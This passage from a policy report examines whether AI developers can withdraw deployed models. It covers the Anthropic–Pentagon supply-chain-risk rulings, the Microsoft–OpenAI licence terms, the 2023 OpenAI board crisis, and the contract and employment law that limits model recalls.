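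Judge Lin answered much of this. Every advanced model is a black box, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies'. The Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. Anthropic stood out because it had objected openly, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do. These points answer the accusation of sabotage well. They are weaker against the simpler view that a military should prefer suppliers who set no conditions, but Judge Lin didn't dispute that view. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked. She objected to the label, and to the attempt to cut Anthropic off from the rest of the government and from every defence contractor.

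### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth's designation rested on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it by two votes to one on 25 September.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
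| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise "subvert" a system | A similar list, ending in "manipulate" |
| Whether open contract terms count | No, the law is aimed at covert acts | Yes, and no bad motive is needed |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
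| Warning the company | The Pentagon had to do so first | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Milder measures | No sign that the Pentagon considered any | The Pentagon could choose a "clean break" |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The D.C. Circuit majority relied on the ordinary meaning of two verbs. As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, it took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither word, on this reading, implies a bad motive. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". (CCIA is a technology trade association that had filed a brief on Anthropic's side.)

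Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use systems that stay "trapped in amber". On this reasoning, Anthropic's control over future models was enough, even if it had none over the present one.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that Anthropic's conduct was not a supply chain risk under the 2018 law. Because "manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, she read it as covering deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, Congress did not mean it to cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation once it is "willing and able to enforce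 contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Any company that replaced Anthropic would then have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts disagree less about the statutes than the outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252. But on free speech, they drew opposite conclusions from much the same history. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. The majority reasoned that Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety can't explain what happened in February, because Anthropic had campaigned for years when the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Judge Lin observed that the usage restrictions weren't new either. They had been in force for two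 years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and the threat of a designation came only after the argument became public.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with earlier decisions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C.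 Circuit had reversed rulings favouring the executive.

### The trouble with an off switch

A developer that gives a customer a copy of a model without an off switch has to trust the customer to respect the developer's limits on its use. A built-in switch would let the developer shut the copy down, but the customer may buy something else rather than trust the developer not to do so at a bad moment.

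The Pentagon belongs to the second group of customers. In his memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that the military "needs full access" to any Anthropic models built into its sensitive systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Giving the Pentagon a model that its supplier could turn off would have confirmed Michael's fears.

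In court, Anthropic's best defence was that it had no power to enforce the limits it wanted the Pentagon to respect. The argument persuaded Judge Lin but failed in the D.C. Circuit. Not having an off switch therefore didn't make Anthropic acceptable to the Pentagon, although having one would surely have made its case harder to argue.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling also makes an off switch legally riskier for any company selling to the US government. If "deny" means declining to allow a function, a supplier that can turn off a model when a customer breaks its terms can literally deny that function. Judge Henderson's phrase "willing and able" fits such a supplier better than it fits Anthropic, which could not act on the installed copy. A supplier could reduce its legal risk by removing the switch, accepting the "any lawful use" clause, or both. Requiring a key held by the developer to run the copy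 would raise the same objection.

Other customers may be easier to persuade. Businesses that use Claude over a network already depend on a model that someone else can withdraw, and the events of 12 June showed how quickly that can happen. Many accept the risk because they would lose only money or a few days' work in an interruption. A hospital or an electricity company might see the risk more as the Pentagon does. Advance notice, or a switch that needed an independent party's approval, could make the arrangement more acceptable, but notice would also give customers time to prepare to defy the order.

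### What Anthropic could still withhold

Anthropic kept some power over the Pentagon because it could decline to supply new models. Claude can't be patched like ordinary software. To change how it behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon then has to test and install in place of the old one. An upgrade therefore needs both sides' agreement.

This power seems to have had some value, since parts of the government evidently still wanted Anthropic's newest work while Pentagon lawyers were defending the company's exclusion. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April, less than six weeks after the President's ban and shortly after Judge Lin had blocked it. By her account, the press soon reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model. Senior White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together on it.

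The government could also have tried to take this power away. Hegseth had raised the Defense Production Act in February, and the President warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out. Judge Lin noted that using the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security a few days before the government declared it a threat. A supplier whose model is hard to replace has more bargaining power, but a government also has more reason to compel it.

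Withholding new models works slowly, and the copy a customer already has can still do everything it could when it was installed, even after it falls well behind its rivals. This approach suits a developer that wants better terms in the next contract, but it is little use if the developer thinks the installed model is dangerous, and it could make matters worse. Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare partly because Claude wasn't reliable enough for it. If the Pentagon had gone ahead anyway and Anthropic had responded by withholding its newer models, the Pentagon would have been left using an older, probably less reliable one.

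## Partners with a licence to the technology

Anthropic could withhold newer models from the Pentagon because it had never promised to supply them. A business partner may have such a promise, in a licence that covers future models as well as current ones. The licence can also let the partner keep the weights, alter them and learn how the developer made them. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI is the best-documented example.

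### What a licence can grant

A partner licence is a bundle of separate permissions, and only some of them help the partner once the developer withdraws a model.

| Permission | What the partner can do | After the developer withdraws the model |
|---|---|---|
| Use of outputs | Keep and reuse text, code or images from the model | Keeps the old outputs but gets no new ones |
| Resale of access | Sell use of the model to its own customers | Must stop if the developer runs the servers; may be able to continue if the partner does |
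| Possession of weights | Run the model on its own machines | Can continue if it has the chips and software, but lawfully only while the licence lasts |
| Right to modify | Train the model further for new tasks or to fix faults | Can keep an old copy useful for longer |
| Research methods | Learn how the developer trains its models | Can't run the withdrawn model from this alone, but may be able to build a successor |

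The last two permissions affect how long a partner can hold out against an order. In the first section's example, a licensed partner had 40 left if it obeyed and 70 if it continued alone. Suppose the 70 falls by 5 a month as better models appear elsewhere. The partner is then better off continuing for six months. If the right to modify the model slows the loss to 2 a month, that period grows to 15 months. If the partner can build a good successor, it may never need to return to the developer.

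### The early licence and the AGI exception

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The wording implied that anything OpenAI built after reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) would fall outside the deal.

In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, although OpenAI kept the right to sell access itself. That October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, texted Elon Musk that Microsoft had received "a copy of GPT-3" for its own products. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) reproduces the message, which was an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The message is unusually direct evidence that Microsoft had a working copy of the model as well as access over a network.

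Microsoft invested again in 2021 and 2023 and received more in return each time. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified about the three deals in May 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), the deals gave Microsoft OpenAI's know-how, the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and a role in "major decisions" affecting Microsoft's commercial use of the technology. Nadella explained that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and wanted to build its own knowledge at the same time, GeekWire reports.

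After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Nadella said publicly that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability". The American Bazaar reports that he testified he had wanted customers to know they could count on Microsoft, which gave him a reason to overstate. He was also offering to hire OpenAI's staff, so he may have been counting on their help. Still, he could hardly have promised uninterrupted service unless Microsoft could run the existing models without OpenAI for at least a while.

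The AGI exception was the main known limit on these rights. The 36-page contract from 2019, made public at the trial, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026). The companies later added a financial test. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relays a report that a system also had to be able to generate about $100 billion for early investors.

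Accounts differ on what would have happened next. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) says that Microsoft's commercial rights would have become void. A *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Slashdot's *What is AGI?* says only that OpenAI could have limited access to future technology, which would have let Microsoft keep running every model it already had. OpenAI's 2019 wording fits the narrower version better, since a model built before AGI is still a pre-AGI technology afterwards.

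On either account, the exception would have been a poor way to shut down a dangerous model, because it depended on how capable or profitable OpenAI's systems were. A model that could help someone build a weapon but fell well short of AGI would not have triggered it.

The reported testimony and exhibits describe no other right to recall a delivered model, so OpenAI probably could not have ordered Microsoft to stop running one in these years. But it could restrict how Microsoft used the technology. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that the contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own.

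### The October 2025 terms

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in October 2025, as OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would now include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI could also no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI, because an independent panel would have to verify the claim.

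Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning its confidential methods, would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. But the announcement excludes several things from research, including model weights, the code that runs a model and the code for training it further, and Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these. Microsoft has its own data centres, and these rights let it use nearly everything else it needs to run and modify OpenAI's models by itself.

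In notes on the announcement, Lockwood finds the line between research and other technology unclear, which could matter if OpenAI withdrew a model. The research category includes models "intended for internal deployment or research only". If OpenAI took a model off the market and kept it for study, it might argue that the model now belonged in that category. Microsoft would reply that OpenAI had built the model to sell. Even if OpenAI won, Microsoft's rights could last until 2030, which is far too long to wait in an emergency.

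The guardrails are the only safety condition in the announcement, and they apply to models built after AGI. The announcement doesn't explain who decides which guardrails are appropriate, or whether Microsoft would have to switch a model off if its guardrails failed. It gives OpenAI no power to stop Microsoft from running an earlier model.

### The April 2026 amendment

OpenAI had meanwhile begun looking for other partners. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that Microsoft's exclusive licence was unchanged, but the arrangement was already under strain. The *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft had considered suing Amazon and OpenAI over a $50 billion cloud deal (cited in Quartz, 2026).

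On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI exception no longer applies.

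A non-exclusive licence lets OpenAI deal with Microsoft's competitors, but Microsoft can still use everything it could before. The change makes it harder for OpenAI to withdraw a model completely, because more companies may be serving it. GeekWire reports that Amazon Web Services quickly moved to offer OpenAI's models.

The announcement doesn't mention recall, early termination or safety guardrails. The guardrail condition may have survived, since the new deal amended the October agreement rather than replacing it. On the public evidence, OpenAI still has no clear right to order Microsoft to stop running a model before the end of 2032.

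### Whether Microsoft has a veto

Under ordinary contract law, a company that grants a licence for a fixed term usually can't end it early unless the contract allows this or the other side commits a serious breach. Without a recall clause, OpenAI would have to persuade or pay Microsoft to stop using a model it already had. Microsoft could then veto a complete shutdown, but it couldn't prevent OpenAI from removing the model from ChatGPT.

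Microsoft has also had some say over OpenAI's decisions. At the trial, a Microsoft witness named Wetter acknowledged that the company had effective approval rights over major corporate transactions, having at one point supplied 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit entity. He added that Microsoft had never rejected a request, as GeekWire reports. Microsoft could argue that withdrawing a model was one of the "major decisions" in which it had a right to take part, because withdrawal would affect its commercial use of the technology, even though it isn't a transaction like a merger.

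Nadella denied that any of this amounted to control. He testified that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, not to the company (Waters, 2026, *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*). Musk's lawyer confronted him with his earlier remark that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Nadella replied that he had been talking about the technology, Courthouse News reports.

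A licence to use OpenAI's models also doesn't by itself commit OpenAI to keep supplying them. Under the April announcement, OpenAI's products ship first on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, but OpenAI isn't clearly obliged to release any, so it could probably cancel an unreleased model without Microsoft's consent. Microsoft has also accepted safety or competitive limits before. Under the October terms, if it used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI, it had to keep its models within set limits on computing power.

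Microsoft's position is therefore strongest for models it already has and weakest for models OpenAI has never released. The case is harder if OpenAI releases a new model to everyone except Microsoft, to punish it for keeping an old one. The cloud host in the earlier example complied because keeping a model worth 20 put another 80 at risk. Refusing is worthwhile only if the host thinks the chance of losing the 80 is below 25%, because a quarter of 80 is 20. An ordinary reseller would probably expect a higher chance of losing it. A partner with a licence to future models could sue if the developer withheld them, and might well expect to win.

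Microsoft would still have good reasons to comply with a well-founded safety order. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, so a public fight would hurt it too. If it kept selling a model that OpenAI had called dangerous, it would also have trouble defending itself in court after an accident. These reasons would be weaker if Microsoft suspected that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to gain a commercial advantage.

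OpenAI might soften an order to shut down or restrict a model to protect its relationship with Microsoft, even if its contract gave it a clear right to issue the order. In a document for investors in early 2026, OpenAI warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*.

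### What the full contract would settle

The complete current agreement would answer several questions that the announcements leave open:

- Can OpenAI end the licence for one model on safety grounds, and who judges those grounds?
- Must Microsoft stop running the model while the companies argue?
- Must OpenAI hand over the weights of each new model, and how soon?
- Do OpenAI's restrictions also cover versions that Microsoft has modified?
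- Can a court order Microsoft to stop, or only award damages?

The 2019 contract can't settle these questions for today's models because the companies have rewritten their deal several times since. OpenAI's planned stock-market listing may reveal more. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports the first step, and a public filing normally includes a company's most important contracts. US rules let companies black out details that are confidential and not material to investors. Rijo found that Anthropic used that rule to hide chip prices and revenue targets in its own filing, but OpenAI would struggle to argue that a right to recall its models from Microsoft was immaterial.

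### When the developer is the seller

Some partnerships give the developer more control over the contract with customers. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells the Claude models on Amazon's service, and customers who use them agree to Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic can therefore set rules for those customers directly. Amazon still runs the servers, so a customer whose permission had ended could keep using Claude until Amazon cut off their access.

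The same page refers users of several Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to the public licences that come with the downloadable weights, so Alibaba has little left to withdraw. Google's position would be more like OpenAI's wherever its models run on Apple's servers. Apple would control the machines, and Google's power to end that use would depend on the licence unless Google had also built in a technical lock.

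### When a company changes hands

A licence may come under the control of a company that the developer never chose. US courts generally don't let a licensee transfer a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence to a buyer of its assets without the licensor's consent. But if a company buys the licensee's shares instead, the licensee remains the same legal entity and usually keeps its licence. A developer that wants the right to approve whoever controls its weights needs a clause that covers both asset sales and share sales.

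A partner's bankruptcy makes an urgent recall harder. When a partner files for bankruptcy in the United States, an automatic stay prevents others from taking control of its property without the court's permission. A developer might have to ask a judge before enforcing a demand that the partner delete the model. Courts also often refuse to enforce clauses that end a contract just because one side has gone bankrupt, so the contract should tie the right to recall a dangerous model to the danger rather than to the bankruptcy.

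If the developer goes bankrupt instead, section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a licensee keep using the technology, even if the developer's estate abandons the contract, as long as the licensee goes on paying royalties. The licensee can't demand updates or support. Congress wanted to protect businesses that had come to depend on a licence, but the rule also means that a bankrupt developer's models may keep running with nobody to maintain them.

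Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, went through a bankruptcy auction in late 2026. Google had taken a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language-model technology in 2024. If that licence was still in force, Google could probably have kept using the technology whoever won the auction.

The buyer in such a sale has to honour any restrictions on the platform in the contracts it takes over or in the bankruptcy court's sale order, which that court can enforce. State attorneys general can enforce consumer-protection laws against any owner. But a promise that the old company made only in an internal safety policy might not bind anyone after the sale.

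### Terms that would keep a right of withdrawal

A developer that gives a partner its model weights can still keep a contractual right to recall them. The recall clause would require the partner, within a fixed time after notice, to stop running a named model and every version derived from it, including fine-tuned and compressed copies. The partner should have to stop first and dispute the decision afterwards.

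Few partners would accept a recall clause without protection against abuse, since a developer could invent a danger to hurt a partner that competes with it. The contract could allow a recall only if the developer also withdrew the model from its own customers, which would make a false alarm expensive for both sides. It could also promise a replacement model or compensation, which would reduce the partner's losses from complying.

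A partner that stops running a model may still have the file. Under a deletion clause, one of its senior officers would certify that the partner had destroyed every copy, including backups and copies held by contractors. Nobody can prove that no copy remains, so the certificate works mainly because the partner and the officer could face a fraud claim if it is false.

An audit right makes discovery more likely. With a penalty of 50 and a 20% chance of discovery, the licensed partner from the earlier example still does better by defying the order, which yields an expected 60, than by obeying it, which yields 40. An audit that raised the chance of discovery to 60% would bring the expected penalty to 30, and the partner would gain nothing by defying the order. The auditors would need access to server logs and storage systems, and they could still miss a copy hidden elsewhere.

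The partner's duties to stop using the model and delete its copies should outlast the licence and bind any company that acquires the partner. The contract should also let a court order the partner to stop, because damages would come too late. If the developer went bankrupt, its creditors might prefer royalties to a safety recall, so an independent trustee could hold the right to order a recall in the developer's place.

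A developer has to win these terms before it hands over the weights, when it may be least able to insist on them. In the same 2020 message about GPT-3, Altman told Musk that OpenAI could not compete with Google's DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft still seemed the best way to get them.

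## Staff who can leave together

Even if a contract requires a partner to delete a model, engineers still know how they built it. People who leave a developer can train a similar model elsewhere, or run, fix and improve an existing one. They can't lawfully take the weights, code or confidential documents with them, so on their own they would need a long time to get around a shutdown. They could do it much faster if their new employer already had a lawful copy of the model.

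In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow him, and he was back within five days. The board never ordered anyone to switch off a model, so the episode is evidence about shutdowns only by analogy. But it shows that a developer's staff and main partner can overturn a decision the board had the right to make.

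### Five days in November

Four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI voted to dismiss Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On the evening of Thursday 16 November they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would take over temporarily. According to court exhibits that GeekWire reviewed, Murati warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon on Friday. In its public statement, the board accused him of not being "consistently candid in his communications" with it and gave no examples. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat the same day and resigned within hours.

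By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could hire Altman and his colleagues. OpenAI's directors were also looking for help. In testimony from October 2025, published as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalled a call that weekend about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He disliked the idea and found the other directors "a lot more supportive". The merger did not go ahead because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

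On Sunday the talks about Altman's return failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch. That night dozens of employees announced internally that they were quitting, The Information reported. Around midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new research team at Microsoft (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*).

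The employees' letter appeared on Monday. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces its main passage. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees". They would do so "imminently" unless the board appointed two new independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman, and every current director then resigned. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reports that about 500 people signed at first and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 out of 770 had signed, or 97% (The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023)). The signatories included Murati and Sutskever.

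On Tuesday Altman exchanged messages with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives about who should sit on a new board. They turned down several candidates, whose names are redacted in the public exhibit. That night OpenAI announced Altman's return under a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. The staff didn't get everything they demanded, since D'Angelo stayed, Altman and Brockman remained off the board, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

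### Whether the staff would really have gone

Some signatories apparently did not want to work for Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays a *Business Insider* report that they thought the company slow and bureaucratic and feared losing money on their OpenAI shares. Wccftech reports that a former employee called the threat a bluff.

Almost everyone would have preferred the old OpenAI to Microsoft, but the board was offering an OpenAI without Altman and perhaps without most of the staff. Suppose a researcher values her job at OpenAI at 100 if all her colleagues stay, and that this falls by 1 for every 1% of them who leave.

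| Her alternative | Value to her | Share of colleagues who must leave before she follows |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a job by herself | 30 | More than 70% |
| Join Microsoft and lose her OpenAI shares | 50 | More than 50% |
| Join Microsoft, which replaces the shares | 80 | More than 20% |

The letter gave each employee an idea of how many others might leave. Even if only half of the 747 signers meant it, 48.5% of the staff would have left, and her job would have been worth 51.5. She would have been almost indifferent between staying and moving to Microsoft without compensation, and much better off moving with compensation.

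Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match pay and unvested shares. That is about $32 million per employee, and the total is nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

Toner testified in May 2026 that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats". She said the offer also changed the directors' view of how they could best serve the nonprofit's mission (Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). If the directors had stood firm, Altman would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

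According to Sutskever, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. A nonprofit set up to make AI safe might reasonably close its own company if that would stop the dangerous work, but it gains much less if the staff resume that work for another employer a week later.

### What Microsoft could have run, and what it would have had to rebuild

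During the crisis, Nadella told On with Kara Swisher (2023) that Microsoft had the rights to keep serving the existing product and "to continue the innovation". He said it had the people, computing power and data.

SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, a more careful analysis from the same days, reported that Microsoft had full legal rights and access to the weights of GPT-4, its fine-tuned versions and the image model DALL-E 3, so it could have kept running them without delay. SemiAnalysis was unsure whether Microsoft could also use the training data and code, although both were on Microsoft's cloud. If Microsoft could not use them, SemiAnalysis estimated a delay of four to six months for the new team. A start-up founded by Altman would have lost more than a year, because it would have had to rebuild GPT-4 and compete for scarce chips.

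These estimates are rough. SemiAnalysis wrongly treated the team's move to Microsoft as settled, and its timetable depends on most of the important people arriving together. Microsoft would also have lacked ChatGPT's customers and brand, which stayed with OpenAI.

Nadella's other remarks suggest that he didn't think the licence was enough. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he testified, as Courthouse News reports, and in his deposition he said the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join competitors. Some Microsoft engineers already knew OpenAI's systems from the inside, so the company could probably have kept GPT-4 running without hiring anyone, but it needed OpenAI's researchers to develop later models. Those researchers would have needed Microsoft's licence to run GPT-4 lawfully.

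### Why the board gave way

The board had handled the dismissal badly. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people for an outside investigation, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors acted in a hurry and did not warn key stakeholders, make a full inquiry or let Altman respond. It also found that they expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever said under oath that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced, and that he hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

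Toner said in *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (The TED AI Show, 2024) that the directors acted in secret because they were sure Altman would do everything in his power to undermine them if he found out. But secrecy left them with no allies when the news broke. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", using screenshots mostly from Murati. By Monday he and Murati had both signed the letter against the board.

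The directors also didn't give a safety reason. WilmerHale concluded that the decision came from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner's account is closer to a safety reason, since she says Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, but staff heard none of this at the time. If the board had published test results showing that a model could help someone build a weapon, some of the 747 might have taken its side, though nobody can say how many.

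Employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and SemiAnalysis put the stakes of key employees at more than $10 million each. The sale helps to explain why they wanted Altman back. But anyone who went to Microsoft would lose the chance to sell unless Microsoft made up the difference, which weakened the staff's threat to leave until Microsoft offered to help.

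Many employees were loyal to Altman before any of them had an offer. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of them had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. The resignations announced on Sunday night came before Nadella's post. Others may have signed out of fear. Toner said people who had seen Altman retaliate against critics were afraid to oppose his return, and employees told *Business Insider* they had felt pressure to sign. The directors could not tell which employees had signed reluctantly.

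The staff would probably have revolted even without Microsoft's offer to hire them, but the offer made waiting dangerous for the board. Without it, the directors might have let tempers cool, explained themselves and kept a good part of the company while Altman spent months raising money for a start-up. Because Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and was ready to take everyone, the directors had only days. Sutskever testified that if he had not supported Altman's return, "the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*).

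Both former directors have a reason to emphasize outside pressure over their own mistakes. Most of this evidence comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which didn't resolve the question either. The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) reports that the jurors found only that Musk had sued too late. His lawyers also picked many of the exhibits to support his case.

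### From a dismissal to a shutdown

Dismissing a chief executive works only if most staff keep cooperating, because a new one can't run a company whose staff have left. But switching off a model on the developer's own servers takes only a few engineers with the right access and perhaps a few hours of work. A board with ten loyal engineers could have taken ChatGPT offline that Friday even if the other 760 employees had objected.

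The staff would have had power only after the shutdown. They could have threatened to leave unless the service came back, or gone to Microsoft, which could have kept selling GPT-4 while they built its successor. They would also have had a financial reason to act, because a shutdown would have cut the company's revenue and the value of their shares. But they had risked their jobs for Altman, whom many of them knew personally, and might not have done the same for one model among several. Staff are therefore better able to reverse a shutdown than to prevent one, and whether they try depends largely on whether they think the reason for it is good.

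### Companies that lose their team

Microsoft never had to carry out its plan for OpenAI, but four months later it did something similar with a smaller developer, Inflection. In this kind of deal, a large company hires a developer's founders and leading researchers and pays to license its technology, without buying the company. Google made two such deals. The sums are those reported in the press.

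| Developer and buyer | Who moved | Reported payment | What the remaining company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection and Microsoft, March 2024 | Two of three founders and most of about 70 staff | $650 million | Turned to business customers; capped use of its chatbot, Pi |
| Character.AI and Google, August 2024 | Both founders and about a fifth of the staff | $2.7 billion | Relied more on other developers' models; later barred under-18s from open-ended chats |
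| Windsurf and Google, July 2025 | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 others | $2.4 billion | Sold itself to another start-up, Cognition, within days |

The companies left behind kept formal authority over their own services and used it. Inflection's cap on Pi and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors are both restrictions in this report's sense, and both took effect without the departed founders' consent. Character.AI kept that authority when its founders left, but its bankruptcy auction two years later, in late 2026, put it up for sale.

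The developers had much less control over what they had licensed. All three licences were non-exclusive, so each developer and its buyer could both use the technology. The contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they cover weights or let the developer recall anything. A recall might have achieved little, because the buyer had also hired the people best able to build a replacement.

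A company that loses the team can still switch off a faulty model, but it may no longer have anyone who can retrain the model to remove the fault. If the model is its only product, a shutdown may then mean closing the business, so managers will be slower to order one.

Windsurf's position was different because its coding tool depended heavily on other developers' models. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the company, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with a few days' notice. Windsurf had no copy of Claude to run itself, and the engineers Google hired from it a month later could not have restored that access.

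Regulators have begun to treat such deals as takeovers. In September 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team, together with the licence, counted as a merger it could review. It cleared the deal because it saw little threat to competition. A competition review would not normally cover whether Inflection could still withdraw its models.

### What the law can hold back

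Non-compete clauses bar employees from leaving for a rival, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, makes them void for almost all employees. Since 2024 this has applied even to contracts signed in another state. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationally that year, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule, and many states outside California still enforce the clauses. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some researchers to stay out of the industry for up to a year after leaving.

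A one-year non-compete would have mattered in 2023, because a year is at least twice the delay that SemiAnalysis expected at Microsoft. But a non-compete also makes it harder for a researcher to quit over a danger her employer is ignoring, and it doesn't restrict a partner that already has the weights.

Trade-secret law is narrower. A US court can order a former employee to return files and can forbid the new employer to use particular secrets. Under the federal statute, it can't bar people from a job merely because of what they know. The law therefore works best against someone who copies files. Anthony Levandowski downloaded more than 14,000 files before he left Google's self-driving car project. Uber, which had bought his new company, settled the resulting lawsuit after a year by giving up shares worth about $245 million. An engineer who remembers which training methods failed saves the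 new employer months of work without leaving a download record.

OpenAI would have had a weaker claim than Google did, because it could hardly have accused Microsoft of stealing models and methods that Microsoft had paid to use. It might have won a dispute over research outside the licence, but probably not until long after the new team had caught up.

### Staff who want more restrictions

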